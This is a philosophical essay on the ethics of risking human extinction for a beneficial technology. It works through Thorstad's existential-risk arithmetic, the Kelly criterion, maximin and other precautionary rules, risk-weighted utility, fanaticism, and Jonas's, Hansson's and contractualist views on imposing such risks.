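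Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same 20% risk of extinction, for ever. Surviving this century is worth about five centuries, this one plus an average of four more. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth a tenth of that, or half a century. If the risk is 2% in every century, surviving this one is worth 50 centuries, and halving this century's risk to 1% is worth a hundredth of that, or again half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, whatever the risk was.

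Reducing extinction risk by a fixed amount is worth less in a more dangerous world. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 50 years of human history if the risk is 2% per century, but only 5 years if the risk is 20% per century. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same reduction was worth 10 million years.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the larger figures. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half as much as the present century. If the second century is instead worth four times as much as the first, the third nine times as much and so on, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If every century has the same value, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

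Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates. One error is treating a reduction in total risk over a vast period as easy to achieve. In Bostrom's calculation, reducing risk by one percentage point means raising humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years by one percentage point. To have even a 1% chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its average extinction risk below about 1 in 2 million per century, which preventing one disaster now would not achieve.

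### Will the danger pass?

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high for a few centuries and then fall. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and hopes that humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology. Thorstad accepts that reducing risk would be much more valuable if we live in such a "time of perils". The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, as a multiple of the present century's value, if the risk otherwise stays at 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

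| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the paper's formula and table both give 16.) The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone with the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die during the year and might as well enjoy the time left.

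He doubts that the risk will fall that far. Uniting the world's countries would give them a reason to protect everyone, but he thinks it would make large countries care at most about twenty times as much, because each already contains at least 5% of the world's people. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And if present risks are high because technology is powerful, future risks could be higher, because technology will be more powerful.

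These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted, but they don't show that one is very unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The reply adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives humanity an expected future of 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives it 10,000. If the two estimates are equally credible, the expected future is 5,500 years, and most of those years come from the lower estimate. A constant yearly risk of 0.018% would give the same result.

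The same thing happens in Thorstad's table. Someone who gives only a 10% probability to the most favourable case, and 90% to the 20% risk lasting for ever, should still value the reduction at about 16 centuries. Including less likely but even longer futures could keep raising the value, so the argument soon depends on tiny probabilities of vast value.

### What each view does to the cutoff

The table compares three versions of the technology described at the start, which would make life 25% better for people now alive and had a cutoff of 20%. In the first, the improvement lasts a century, after which people would have had it anyway. In the second, it lasts forever, and people could not get it without the technology. In the third, it lasts a century, but the technology also ends the dangerous period at once and leaves a risk of 0.01% per century. To keep the sums simple, we assume that other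 dangers strike only at the end of a century, when everyone now alive has died.

| Who counts, and the risk from other dangers | Improvement for a century | Improvement for ever | Improvement for a century and an end to the dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone, with a safe billion years ahead | 1 in 40 million | 20% | no danger to end |
| Everyone, with a 20% risk every century for ever | 4.8% | 20% | 99.95% |
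| Everyone, with a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards | 1 in 26,000 | 20% | 36% |
| Bostrom's rule, with the same two dangerous centuries | 0 | 0 | 36% |

In the third row, for example, humanity can expect five centuries without the technology. Making one of them 25% better raises the total from 5 to 5.25, so the cutoff is 0.25/5.25, or 4.8%. If the technology also ended the danger, humanity could expect about 10,000 centuries instead of five, and almost any risk would be worth taking.

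Counting future generations lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction enormously if the technology's benefits are temporary, leaves it unchanged if they are permanent, and can raise it enormously if the technology would prevent human extinction from other causes. Better medicine and greater wealth would probably arrive eventually by slower routes, so the benefit of getting them sooner is mostly temporary. Anyone who defends a high risk for the sake of future people therefore needs to show that the technology would make humanity permanently safer.

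It is hard to show that a successful launch would end the danger. Thorstad mentions that advanced AI might do so by putting one capable entity in charge of managing risks, but he leaves the idea aside as too complicated for his paper. If there were only a 1% chance that a successful launch would end the danger, the cutoff in the fourth row would fall from 36% to about 0.6%. The cutoff in the third row would still be 95%, because a constant 20% risk leaves so little future to lose. A new technology might also create dangers that last for centuries, which would lower these cutoffs.

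Even a cutoff of 36% is no reason to hurry. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work would cut the technology's risk from 10% to 1%. A danger of 20% per century, if it could strike in any year, would expose humanity to about a 2% chance of extinction during those ten years. Launching now gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching the safe period, waiting ten years gives it about 97%, and never launching gives it 64%.

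## Can expected value be trusted when everything is at stake?

If extinction counts as zero, a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk short of certain extinction in an expected value calculation. Scott Alexander's rule against staking everything on a single bet, however good, would prevent this. He takes the rule from the Kelly criterion, a formula gamblers and investors use to decide how much of their money to bet.

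### The gambler who bets everything

Alexander's gambler has 1,000 dollars and can bet once a day on a coin toss at even odds. She is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so every dollar she bets becomes 1.50 dollars on average. She maximises expected value by betting all her money every day. After five days she would have about 7,600 dollars on average, but a 76% chance of having nothing. After 50 days the average would be over 600 billion dollars, but her chance of having any money left would be about 1 in 1.8 million.

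She does better if she bets a fixed fraction f of whatever she has. A win then multiplies her money by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series she wins about three-quarters of her bets, so her typical growth rate per bet is

G(f) = 0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f).

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is fastest when the two changes balance, which happens when

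0.75 / (1 + f) = 0.25 / (1 − f).

This gives f = 0.5, so she should bet half her money each time. For an even-odds bet with a chance p of winning, the same steps give f = 2p − 1.

| Share of her money bet each day | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet | Typical result after 50 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% | $9,600 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% | $118,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | $693,000 |
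| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% | $39,000 |
| 90% | 45% | −9% | $9 |
| 100% | 50% | Ruin | Nothing |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake because it includes rare winning streaks that pay enormous sums. But a typical gambler who stakes more than about 84% of her money on each bet will lose money, even though the bet is heavily in her favour.

### Ten gambles with the whole world

Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets, which people should take whenever much less than the whole world is at stake. A technology that could kill everyone stakes the whole world, and making that outcome less likely improves the odds without reducing the stake. Humanity can't hold back half its members the way a gambler can hold back half her money, because the disaster would reach everyone. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet might survive some disasters, but no such settlement exists.

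He compares two worlds that each try ten technologies, each with a 50% chance of going badly. In one world, the technologies are like nuclear power, so some people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other, any failure would kill everyone, so humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

Maximizing expected value can justify every step on the way to that result. Imagine ten technologies that would each double the value of the future and each carry a 49% risk of extinction, just under the 50% at which a doubling breaks even. After all ten, the expected value of the future is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840. Most people would call this a disastrous plan. A defender of expected value can answer that the future can't keep doubling in value. If there is a limit to how good life can get, the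 later technologies add less, and their expected benefit stops justifying the risk well before the tenth.

Over a long series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. The rule has no such advantage on a single bet, so it doesn't forbid staking everything once. If a gambler can bet only once and values every dollar equally, betting everything gives her 1,500 dollars on average, while betting half gives her 1,250. A gambler who would hate to be penniless may still hold some money back, but her reason is how much that money matters to her, not the rule's long-run advantage.

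The rule is also far too strict if applied literally to survival. The stake 2p − 1 is less than 100% unless winning is certain, so a Kelly gambler would never bet everything, even if the risk of losing were one in a trillion. Alexander doesn't apply the rule this strictly. He points out that the first vaccination carried a tiny chance of producing a germ that killed everyone, and he finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to build AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

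In that world, refusing the gamble also carries a risk of ruin. The Kelly formula can't compare two choices that might both end with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and any chance of that outcome makes the expected logarithm minus infinity too. The gambler doesn't have this problem because she can refuse the bet and keep her 1,000 dollars.

### When the worst outcome decides

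Calculating expected value also requires probabilities, and for a new technology these may be little better than guesses. Stefánsson suggests in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to such risks may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, know only which outcomes are more likely than others, or don't know even that.

The best-known rule for choosing with no knowledge of the probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates its weakness with two options. One yields either 7 or 6, and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because 6 is better than 5. If the better result is 99% likely in both cases, this means giving up a 99% chance of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of being one unit worse off.

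The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Mirror bacteria nearly meet all four of Gardiner's conditions. Nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, chemists can get most of the benefits without making an organism, the worst outcome is intolerable, and biologists can describe how it might happen. A machine that might cure ageing fits less well, because people who are about to die care a lot about what they could gain. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to Gardiner's whole approach. It uses examples from navigation to argue that a variety of precautionary practices fits our intuitions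 better than his one principle does.

If humanity is safe without a technology, maximin forbids any risk of extinction from it. But if something else might also kill everyone, refusing has the same worst outcome as going ahead. Maximin then ranks the two as equal, whether the technology's risk is 1% or 90%. The natural tie-break, comparing the next-worst outcomes, favours the technology at any risk, because survivors are better off with it. Gardiner's conditions avoid this result only because they aren't met when neither choice guarantees an acceptable minimum.

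Two cautious rules can also disagree when every option carries some danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome of acting is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing.

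Under another rule, minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what they get and the best they could have got. If they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, their regret is 7 units. If they add it and it turns out to be unnecessary or ineffective, their regret is 5. So this rule favours adding it.

While thinking about nuclear deterrence, Gregory Kavka developed a rule for people who know only which of two disasters is more likely. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (Kavka, 1987), he describes a superpower that threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons if it is attacked with them. He warns that this retaliation might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the air to destroy the human race. If the superpower gave up the threat, its rival might come to dominate the world. Kavka thought domination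 after giving up the threat was more likely than extinction from keeping it, but that extinction would be worse.

He thought that neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle such a choice. His disaster avoidance principle is to choose the option that makes a disaster of either kind least likely. He concluded that deterrence was permissible, at least on utilitarian grounds.

The principle works only if the two disasters are about equally bad. It would accept a 2% risk of extinction to avoid a 3% risk of foreign domination. That is a terrible choice for anyone who agrees with Parfit about future generations, because people can recover from domination. McMahan (1986) adds that the debate about whether it was better to be "red" or dead oversimplified the choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, since a country might be conquered even if it was armed, or bombed even if it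 had disarmed. So even the modest judgement that deterrence made disaster less likely was open to dispute.

When extinction is the only disaster in question, however, the principle sensibly favors the option with the better chance of survival, which maximin can't do. The table applies each rule to the technology discussed earlier, which would raise the value of the future from 100 to 125.

| Rule | Highest accepted risk if humanity is otherwise safe | Highest accepted risk if the technology would remove a 10% chance of extinction |
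|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20% | 28% |
| Maximin | None | No answer |
| Minimax regret | None | Anything short of certainty |
| Disaster avoidance | None | 10% |

The minimax regret result changes so completely because people might now refuse the technology and then die of the other danger. They would lose a future worth 125, compared with 100 for people whom the technology kills needlessly. The rule ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion chance of another danger would have the same effect as a 10% chance. Only expected value and disaster avoidance respond sensibly to the size of the other danger, and both require some knowledge of the probabilities.

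Disaster avoidance ignores ordinary benefits, and so does Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. Kavka gives a reason to treat some benefits differently from others. He strongly doubts that we may do someone a serious injustice to benefit others, but finds it more plausible that we may do so to prevent a disaster that itself involves grave injustices. On that view, a technology that would protect humanity from other dangers may be worth some risk of extinction, even if one that would only make people richer is not.

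### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Expected value can already favour caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Expected value favours the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three, because death is so much worse than a skin complaint. But death gets this weight only because it is so bad, with nothing added for its being the worst outcome.

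Some philosophers think that people may reasonably add that extra weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 versus 49, but it still seems reasonable to choose the first.

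Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In expected value, the weight is that chance, p. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as p^k with k above 1. If k is 1.5, an even chance gets a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, so the gamble on 100 birds is worth only about 35 birds for certain.

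The same weighting changes the risk cutoff for a dangerous technology. With a safe baseline and extinction at zero, going ahead is worth (1 − d)^k × U₁, so the cutoff becomes

d* = 1 − (U₀/U₁)^(1/k).

| k | An even chance of 100 birds is worth | Cutoff if the future would be 25% better | Cutoff if it would be twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 50 birds | 20% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 35 birds | 14% | 37% |
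| 2 | 25 birds | 11% | 29% |
| 3 | 12.5 birds | 7% | 21% |

This caution is separate from the diminishing utility of extra consumption, which makes the benefits smaller. Both lower the cutoff, but neither brings it to zero. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If so, a moderate form of the principle would lower the cutoff rather than impose a ban.

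A comment on the forum post *Longtermism risk and extinction* suggests a simpler explanation for the birdwatcher's choice. A day without birds might feel bad in a way that the number of birds doesn't capture. If her caution is a fear of disappointment, it gives little reason to be cautious about extinction, which would leave nobody to be disappointed.

### When survival itself looks like a gamble

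Extra caution need not favour survival. Pettigrew addresses longtermists, people who think that securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. In his example, someone can give money to a fund that makes extinction slightly less likely, or to one that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The money changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 either way. (One sentence in his paper has one in ten thousand, but his formulas use the smaller figure.)

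He considers four possible futures. In the best, 10 billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ happy years. In the worst, the same number live in unremitting pain for as long, perhaps enslaved by a small elite, and he values this at −10¹⁹. The other two, a middling future and extinction within a century, have tiny values in comparison. He gives extinction a 1% chance, the happy future 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. The remaining probability goes to the middling future.

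Expected value favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. Setting k to 1.5 reverses the result. The weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the moderately cautious person should prefer the fund that works towards extinction.

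Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, eight mountaineers are roped together, and their leader has to decide, without asking the others, whether to cross a dangerous section. Three would want to turn back and five would want to go on. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who might harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious about risk, so even a bold donor should perhaps act cautiously on humanity's behalf. Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on this conclusion. He expects many readers to decide instead that something is wrong with the longtermists' moral assumptions, but he is agnostic himself.

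Pettigrew's result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but it depends heavily on other numbers. At a k of about 1.4 or less, the same person favours survival again. He shows that this also happens at a k of 1.5 if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

The low odds he gives the happy future matter even more. If the happy future had a 50% chance and the miserable one 0.5%, the happy one would still be a hundred times likelier, but k would have to exceed about 7.7 before extinction looked better. Someone that cautious would rather see one bird for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100.

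Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the mountaineering argument. If people feel that the leader should turn back, they argue, a more natural explanation is that going on would expose the others to serious harm without their consent. Consent would also explain why many people think a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she knows nothing about his general attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that a duty not to impose such risks without consent fits these intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious does, not that the duty exists.

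They also doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. They imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, while a different child, born in her stable thirties, would be certain to be fairly satisfied. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold, so whichever she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

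Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent tyranny. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a decent future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They add that humanity could end peacefully and voluntarily only if everyone cooperated, so any realistic attempt to cause extinction would be violent and could make a miserable future more likely.

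These are strong objections to trying to cause extinction, but they don't show that extinction is always the worst outcome. Maximin leads to an extreme version of Pettigrew's result, since even the smallest chance of a future worse than nothing would make extinction the cautious choice. A person who fears such a future should judge a technology that might bring permanent tyranny more harshly than one equally likely to kill everyone.

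### Very small probabilities

Some writers think that a small chance of disaster matters more than everything else in decisions about climate change. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues that we can't know whether they are right without a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. If it is bad enough, even a minute chance of it can determine which option has the highest expected value.

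Philosophers call this fanaticism. On the earlier estimate of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten billion saves 12.5 million lives on average. Someone maximizing expected value should therefore let a million living people die to achieve a reduction too small to measure.

The same reasoning can favour a reckless gamble. If a technology had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing 10⁴⁰ happy lives, its expected benefit would be 10²⁸ lives, and expected value would favour using it even if it would kill everyone in every other case. Nobody can confidently rule out such a small chance, so the decision would depend on how many future lives someone could imagine.

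Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback. A 99% chance of saving a hundred million people seems better than saving a million for certain. Keep multiplying the number of people by 100 and the chance by 0.99, and each new gamble seems better than the last. After about 2,300 steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in ten billion. To avoid preferring that gamble to saving the million, one has to hold that at some step a 1% fall in the odds matters more than a hundredfold increase in the number of people saved. It is hard to say which step, but this seems a smaller problem than letting a million people die for a tiny chance of saving vastly more.

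One remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. In the 1770s, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the day, which is about that size. This may be reasonable for one's own death, but applied to human extinction, it would mean ignoring a risk that amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Even with a threshold of one in a million, it would mean ignoring 8,000 expected deaths.

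Ignored risks also add up. If 1,000 laboratories each took a risk of extinction just under one in a million every year, each could call its own risk negligible, but the total risk over a century would be nearly 10%. The period chosen matters too, because a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 falls below one in a million when counted monthly. Applying the threshold to the total risk over a stated period would solve both problems, but people would then have to estimate and add up all the small risks before ignoring any of them. Very small estimates are unreliable anyway because, as *Existential Risk* explains, most of the danger may lie in the chance that the calculation is wrong.

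A threshold could also discourage useful work. According to Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, many people are drawn to effective altruism because they want to be highly confident that they are doing good. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction will almost certainly achieve nothing. But 10,000 people who each have a separate chance of that size have about a 1% chance together, and they lose it if each decides the effort is pointless.

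Another remedy is to ask whether a danger is plausible before asking how probable it is. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes a minimum level of plausibility that a catastrophe should reach before it justifies precautions. Gardiner's fourth condition is a version of this, and Henry Shue calls his version an "anti-paranoia requirement". Such a test would rule out the earlier example of a falling pencil that ends the world, but mirror bacteria would probably pass it. It would not settle what to do about the Large Hadron Collider, because physicists could describe a way for black holes to destroy the Earth but had strong evidence that it would not happen.

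The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ignoring extreme outcomes could be a serious mistake. His "dismal theorem" concerns disasters whose probability falls too slowly as their severity rises. For example, there might be an endless series of possible disasters, each ten times as bad as the one before. If each is a hundredth as likely as the last, the worst ones hardly affect the expected loss. But if each is a tenth as likely, they all add the same amount, and the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman thought climate change might be like the second case, because there is too little data to know how quickly the chance of extreme warming falls. Under the theorem's assumptions, people should give up almost anything now to avoid such a danger.

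The expected loss is infinite only if losses have no limit, as in Weitzman's model, where utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. If extinction is the worst that can happen and its badness is finite, the series stops there and the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman recognised that putting a finite value on the loss of civilisation would remove the infinity, but the result would then depend heavily on that value, so we would again need Broome's moral judgement. The theorem also can't help us choose when doing without a technology leaves people exposed to disasters of the same kind, because both choices then have an infinite expected loss.

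## Who may expose everyone to such a risk?

A gamble can be worth taking and still be wrong to impose on someone. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one repairman can stop it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finished. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a manager who minimises expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the man in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

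A developer whose technology might kill everyone is risking his own life too. Sharing the risk may show that he is sincere, but it doesn't give him anyone else's permission. If a captain sails into a hurricane to earn a bonus, his passengers have a complaint against him even though he could drown with them.

### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), held that no one may take certain gambles. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, his rule is that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever "be made a stake in the hazards of action". He included the essence because a technology might leave people alive but without dignity. Their failure to complain would not excuse this, since their makers might have shaped their wishes.

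One of his reasons is that human power has outgrown human foresight. Older moral codes mostly concerned dealings between people who would soon see the results. With modern technology, small decisions together change the whole planet, and past experience is a poor guide to their distant effects. Jonas therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people picture what a new technology might do to later generations vividly enough to feel afraid, and give bad forecasts priority over good ones.

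He also thought people have a duty to their descendants. Those who don't exist yet can't claim any rights, so he modelled the duty on a parent's care for a newborn, who can't demand or repay it. He rejected the idea that people must improve the human condition whatever the consequences.

Jonas tried to base the duty on nature, arguing that all life strives to continue. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* finds this unconvincing and offers a more modest argument. A moral principle that binds people now must also be meant to hold in the future, so it gives us a reason to care whether anyone is left to follow it. But someone can believe that people must keep their promises without believing that there must always be people to make them. The argument would also allow other moral beings to replace us.

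The most serious objection to the rule is that inaction can endanger humanity too, as Bostrom argues about superintelligence. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a device for deflecting it had a 1% chance of doing the same, the rule, taken literally, would forbid using the device.

Jonas probably didn't want that. A more plausible version of his principle would forbid people to risk human extinction merely to make life better, but allow them to do so if this lowers the total risk of extinction. Greater wealth and longer lives would then not count in favour of a dangerous technology. This is close to Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. This version is easy to abuse, since any inventor can claim that his technology will prevent a worse disaster. Fear doesn't settle whether to allow the technology either, because people can picture a plague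 it would have stopped as vividly as they can picture it killing them.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson asks when others may expose a particular person to a risk, and answers that people may exchange risks. Strangers may endanger you by driving, for example, if you may do the same to them and the whole arrangement leaves you better off. He reaches this view by fixing problems with two simpler rules. Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh it, but this lets one person profit from another's danger. A rule that nobody may expose you to a risk unless you yourself gain more from it than you lose would stop nearly all traffic, because you get nothing from a stranger's drive across town.

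The risks need not be of the same kind. A factory near your home may pollute your air to make something you never use, while a distant factory pollutes someone else's air to make something you do use. His last revision concerns fairness. One class might have safe jobs and most of the benefits of society, while another does the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Both classes would gain, but he thinks the people who bear the danger may also demand a fair share of the gains.

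Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. If it works, it gives a tenth of the population another 100 years of life and does nothing for the rest. People now have 40 years left on average. The technology raises that average to 45 expected years, so it is acceptable under the usual rule in risk analysis. But nine people in ten fall from 40 expected years to 36 and get nothing in return, so it fails Hansson's test.

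If everyone received 20 more years, average expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 54, and the technology might be acceptable. A developer would therefore need a reliable way to share the benefits before taking the risk. Even then, people would not be imposing roughly equal risks on one another, as drivers do. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the owners of an AI company.

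Compensation can't help justify a risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. People often cite compensation when they defend dangerous but useful activities such as driving, where a driver who injures someone can pay for the harm.

Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it doesn't specify who judges whether a risk works to someone's advantage. A woman who cares more about humanity's survival than her own may consider herself worse off under a gamble even if it adds years to her expected life. If officials overrule her, they protect her interests only as they understand them.

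### What each person could reject

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. To decide, they compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option, so they would save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache.

It is less clear what contractualists should say about risk, because a person's complaint may look different before and after the outcome is known. Rüger (2018) explains the dispute in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

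Frick judges the vaccines by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, then the first vaccine is worth 8 to every child and the second is worth 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child would choose the second, whichever child it was. But the second vaccine will leave about a thousand children dead, and death is grounds for a far stronger complaint than a paralysed leg. A contractualist who judges by outcomes therefore chooses the first.

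The same two tests apply to the technology that has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 20 more years. Before the outcome is known, a typical person with 40 years left can expect 54 more years with the technology and 40 without it. On this test, he has no complaint against going ahead, but he could object to a refusal because it would lower his life expectancy by 14 years.

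If contractualists judge by outcomes, the result depends on how they treat complaints that may never arise. If the gamble fails, he loses 40 years. If people refuse a gamble that would have succeeded, he misses 20. Counting every possible complaint in full favours refusal, because 40 is more than 20. But that standard would also forbid countless ordinary acts that have a slight chance of killing someone. Rüger suggests that they could consider how likely complaints are to arise. One way is to multiply each complaint by its probability. The complaint against going ahead is then 10% of 40, or 4 years, and the complaint against refusing is 90% of 20, or 18 years, so this version favours going ahead, as Frick's does.

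The table compares this gamble with a technology that is certain to kill a tenth of the population, chosen at random, and gives the survivors 20 more years.

| What the technology does | Judged beforehand | Judged by outcomes, counting every possible complaint in full | Judged by outcomes, discounting unlikely complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that everyone dies | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
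| A random tenth certainly die | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The discounted version forbids only the massacre, which fits Bostrom's point that a massacre kills some people for the benefit of others. But this makes the chance of extinction look easier to justify than the massacre, while Parfit's view of future generations implies the opposite.

Rüger objects to judging beforehand with an example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 made of heavier glass. You must let him either shoot the person in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom flying glass will slightly disfigure. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her under contractualism. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If life after disfigurement is worth 9.5 out of 10, shooting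 the weak box has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting the others about 9.52. Under Frick's test, you should then let the villain kill the person in the weak box, because that option is better for each hostage beforehand.

It seems strange that painting the glass could make it right to kill her. This is a strong objection to approving the massacre beforehand, but a weaker one to approving the extinction gamble, because the gamble has no weak box and nobody is already doomed.

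### The old, the young and the unborn

People have different amounts of life left to lose, so they don't face the same gamble. In the illustrative figures below, the technology adds 20 years to each person's remaining life if it works.

| Person | Years left without the technology | Years left if it works | Highest risk at which this person's life expectancy doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 73 | 93 | 22% |
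| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Healthy 80-year-old | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Patient with a year to live | 1 | 21 | 95% |

At a 10% risk, all four gain. At 30%, the newborn loses about 8 expected years if the technology goes ahead, while the patient loses about 14 if it is refused. On Frick's test, the patient's complaint is stronger, so the technology may go ahead, even if there are a thousand newborns for every patient. The two complaints are equal at a risk of about 35%, well above the 22% beyond which the newborn expects to lose years.

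Someone might object that the newborn deserves priority because the patient may already have had a long life. Others would give extra weight to whoever is worst off now, and Bostrom finds that this favours launching superintelligence sooner. Poor people tend to have less to lose and more to gain, but they are also the most likely to wait longest for an expensive treatment. An earlier launch may therefore benefit a rich 80-year-old and leave a poor child worse off.

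About three in ten of the world's people are under 18 and can't give valid consent. Usually a guardian decides in the child's interest. A 50-year-old mother might herself gain from a 30% risk but still have to refuse it on behalf of her baby. If adults voted with only their own lives in mind, they could approve a risk that was bad for nearly every child.

Future people have no guardian, and contractualism gives them little protection. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that the standpoints of people we know to exist must take priority over standpoints that may belong to nobody. Any particular person who might live in the year 3000 has almost no chance of existing, so his claim is tiny when judged in advance. Contractualists refuse to add it to the claims of billions of others. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that such doubts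 about adding up claims conflict with longtermism.

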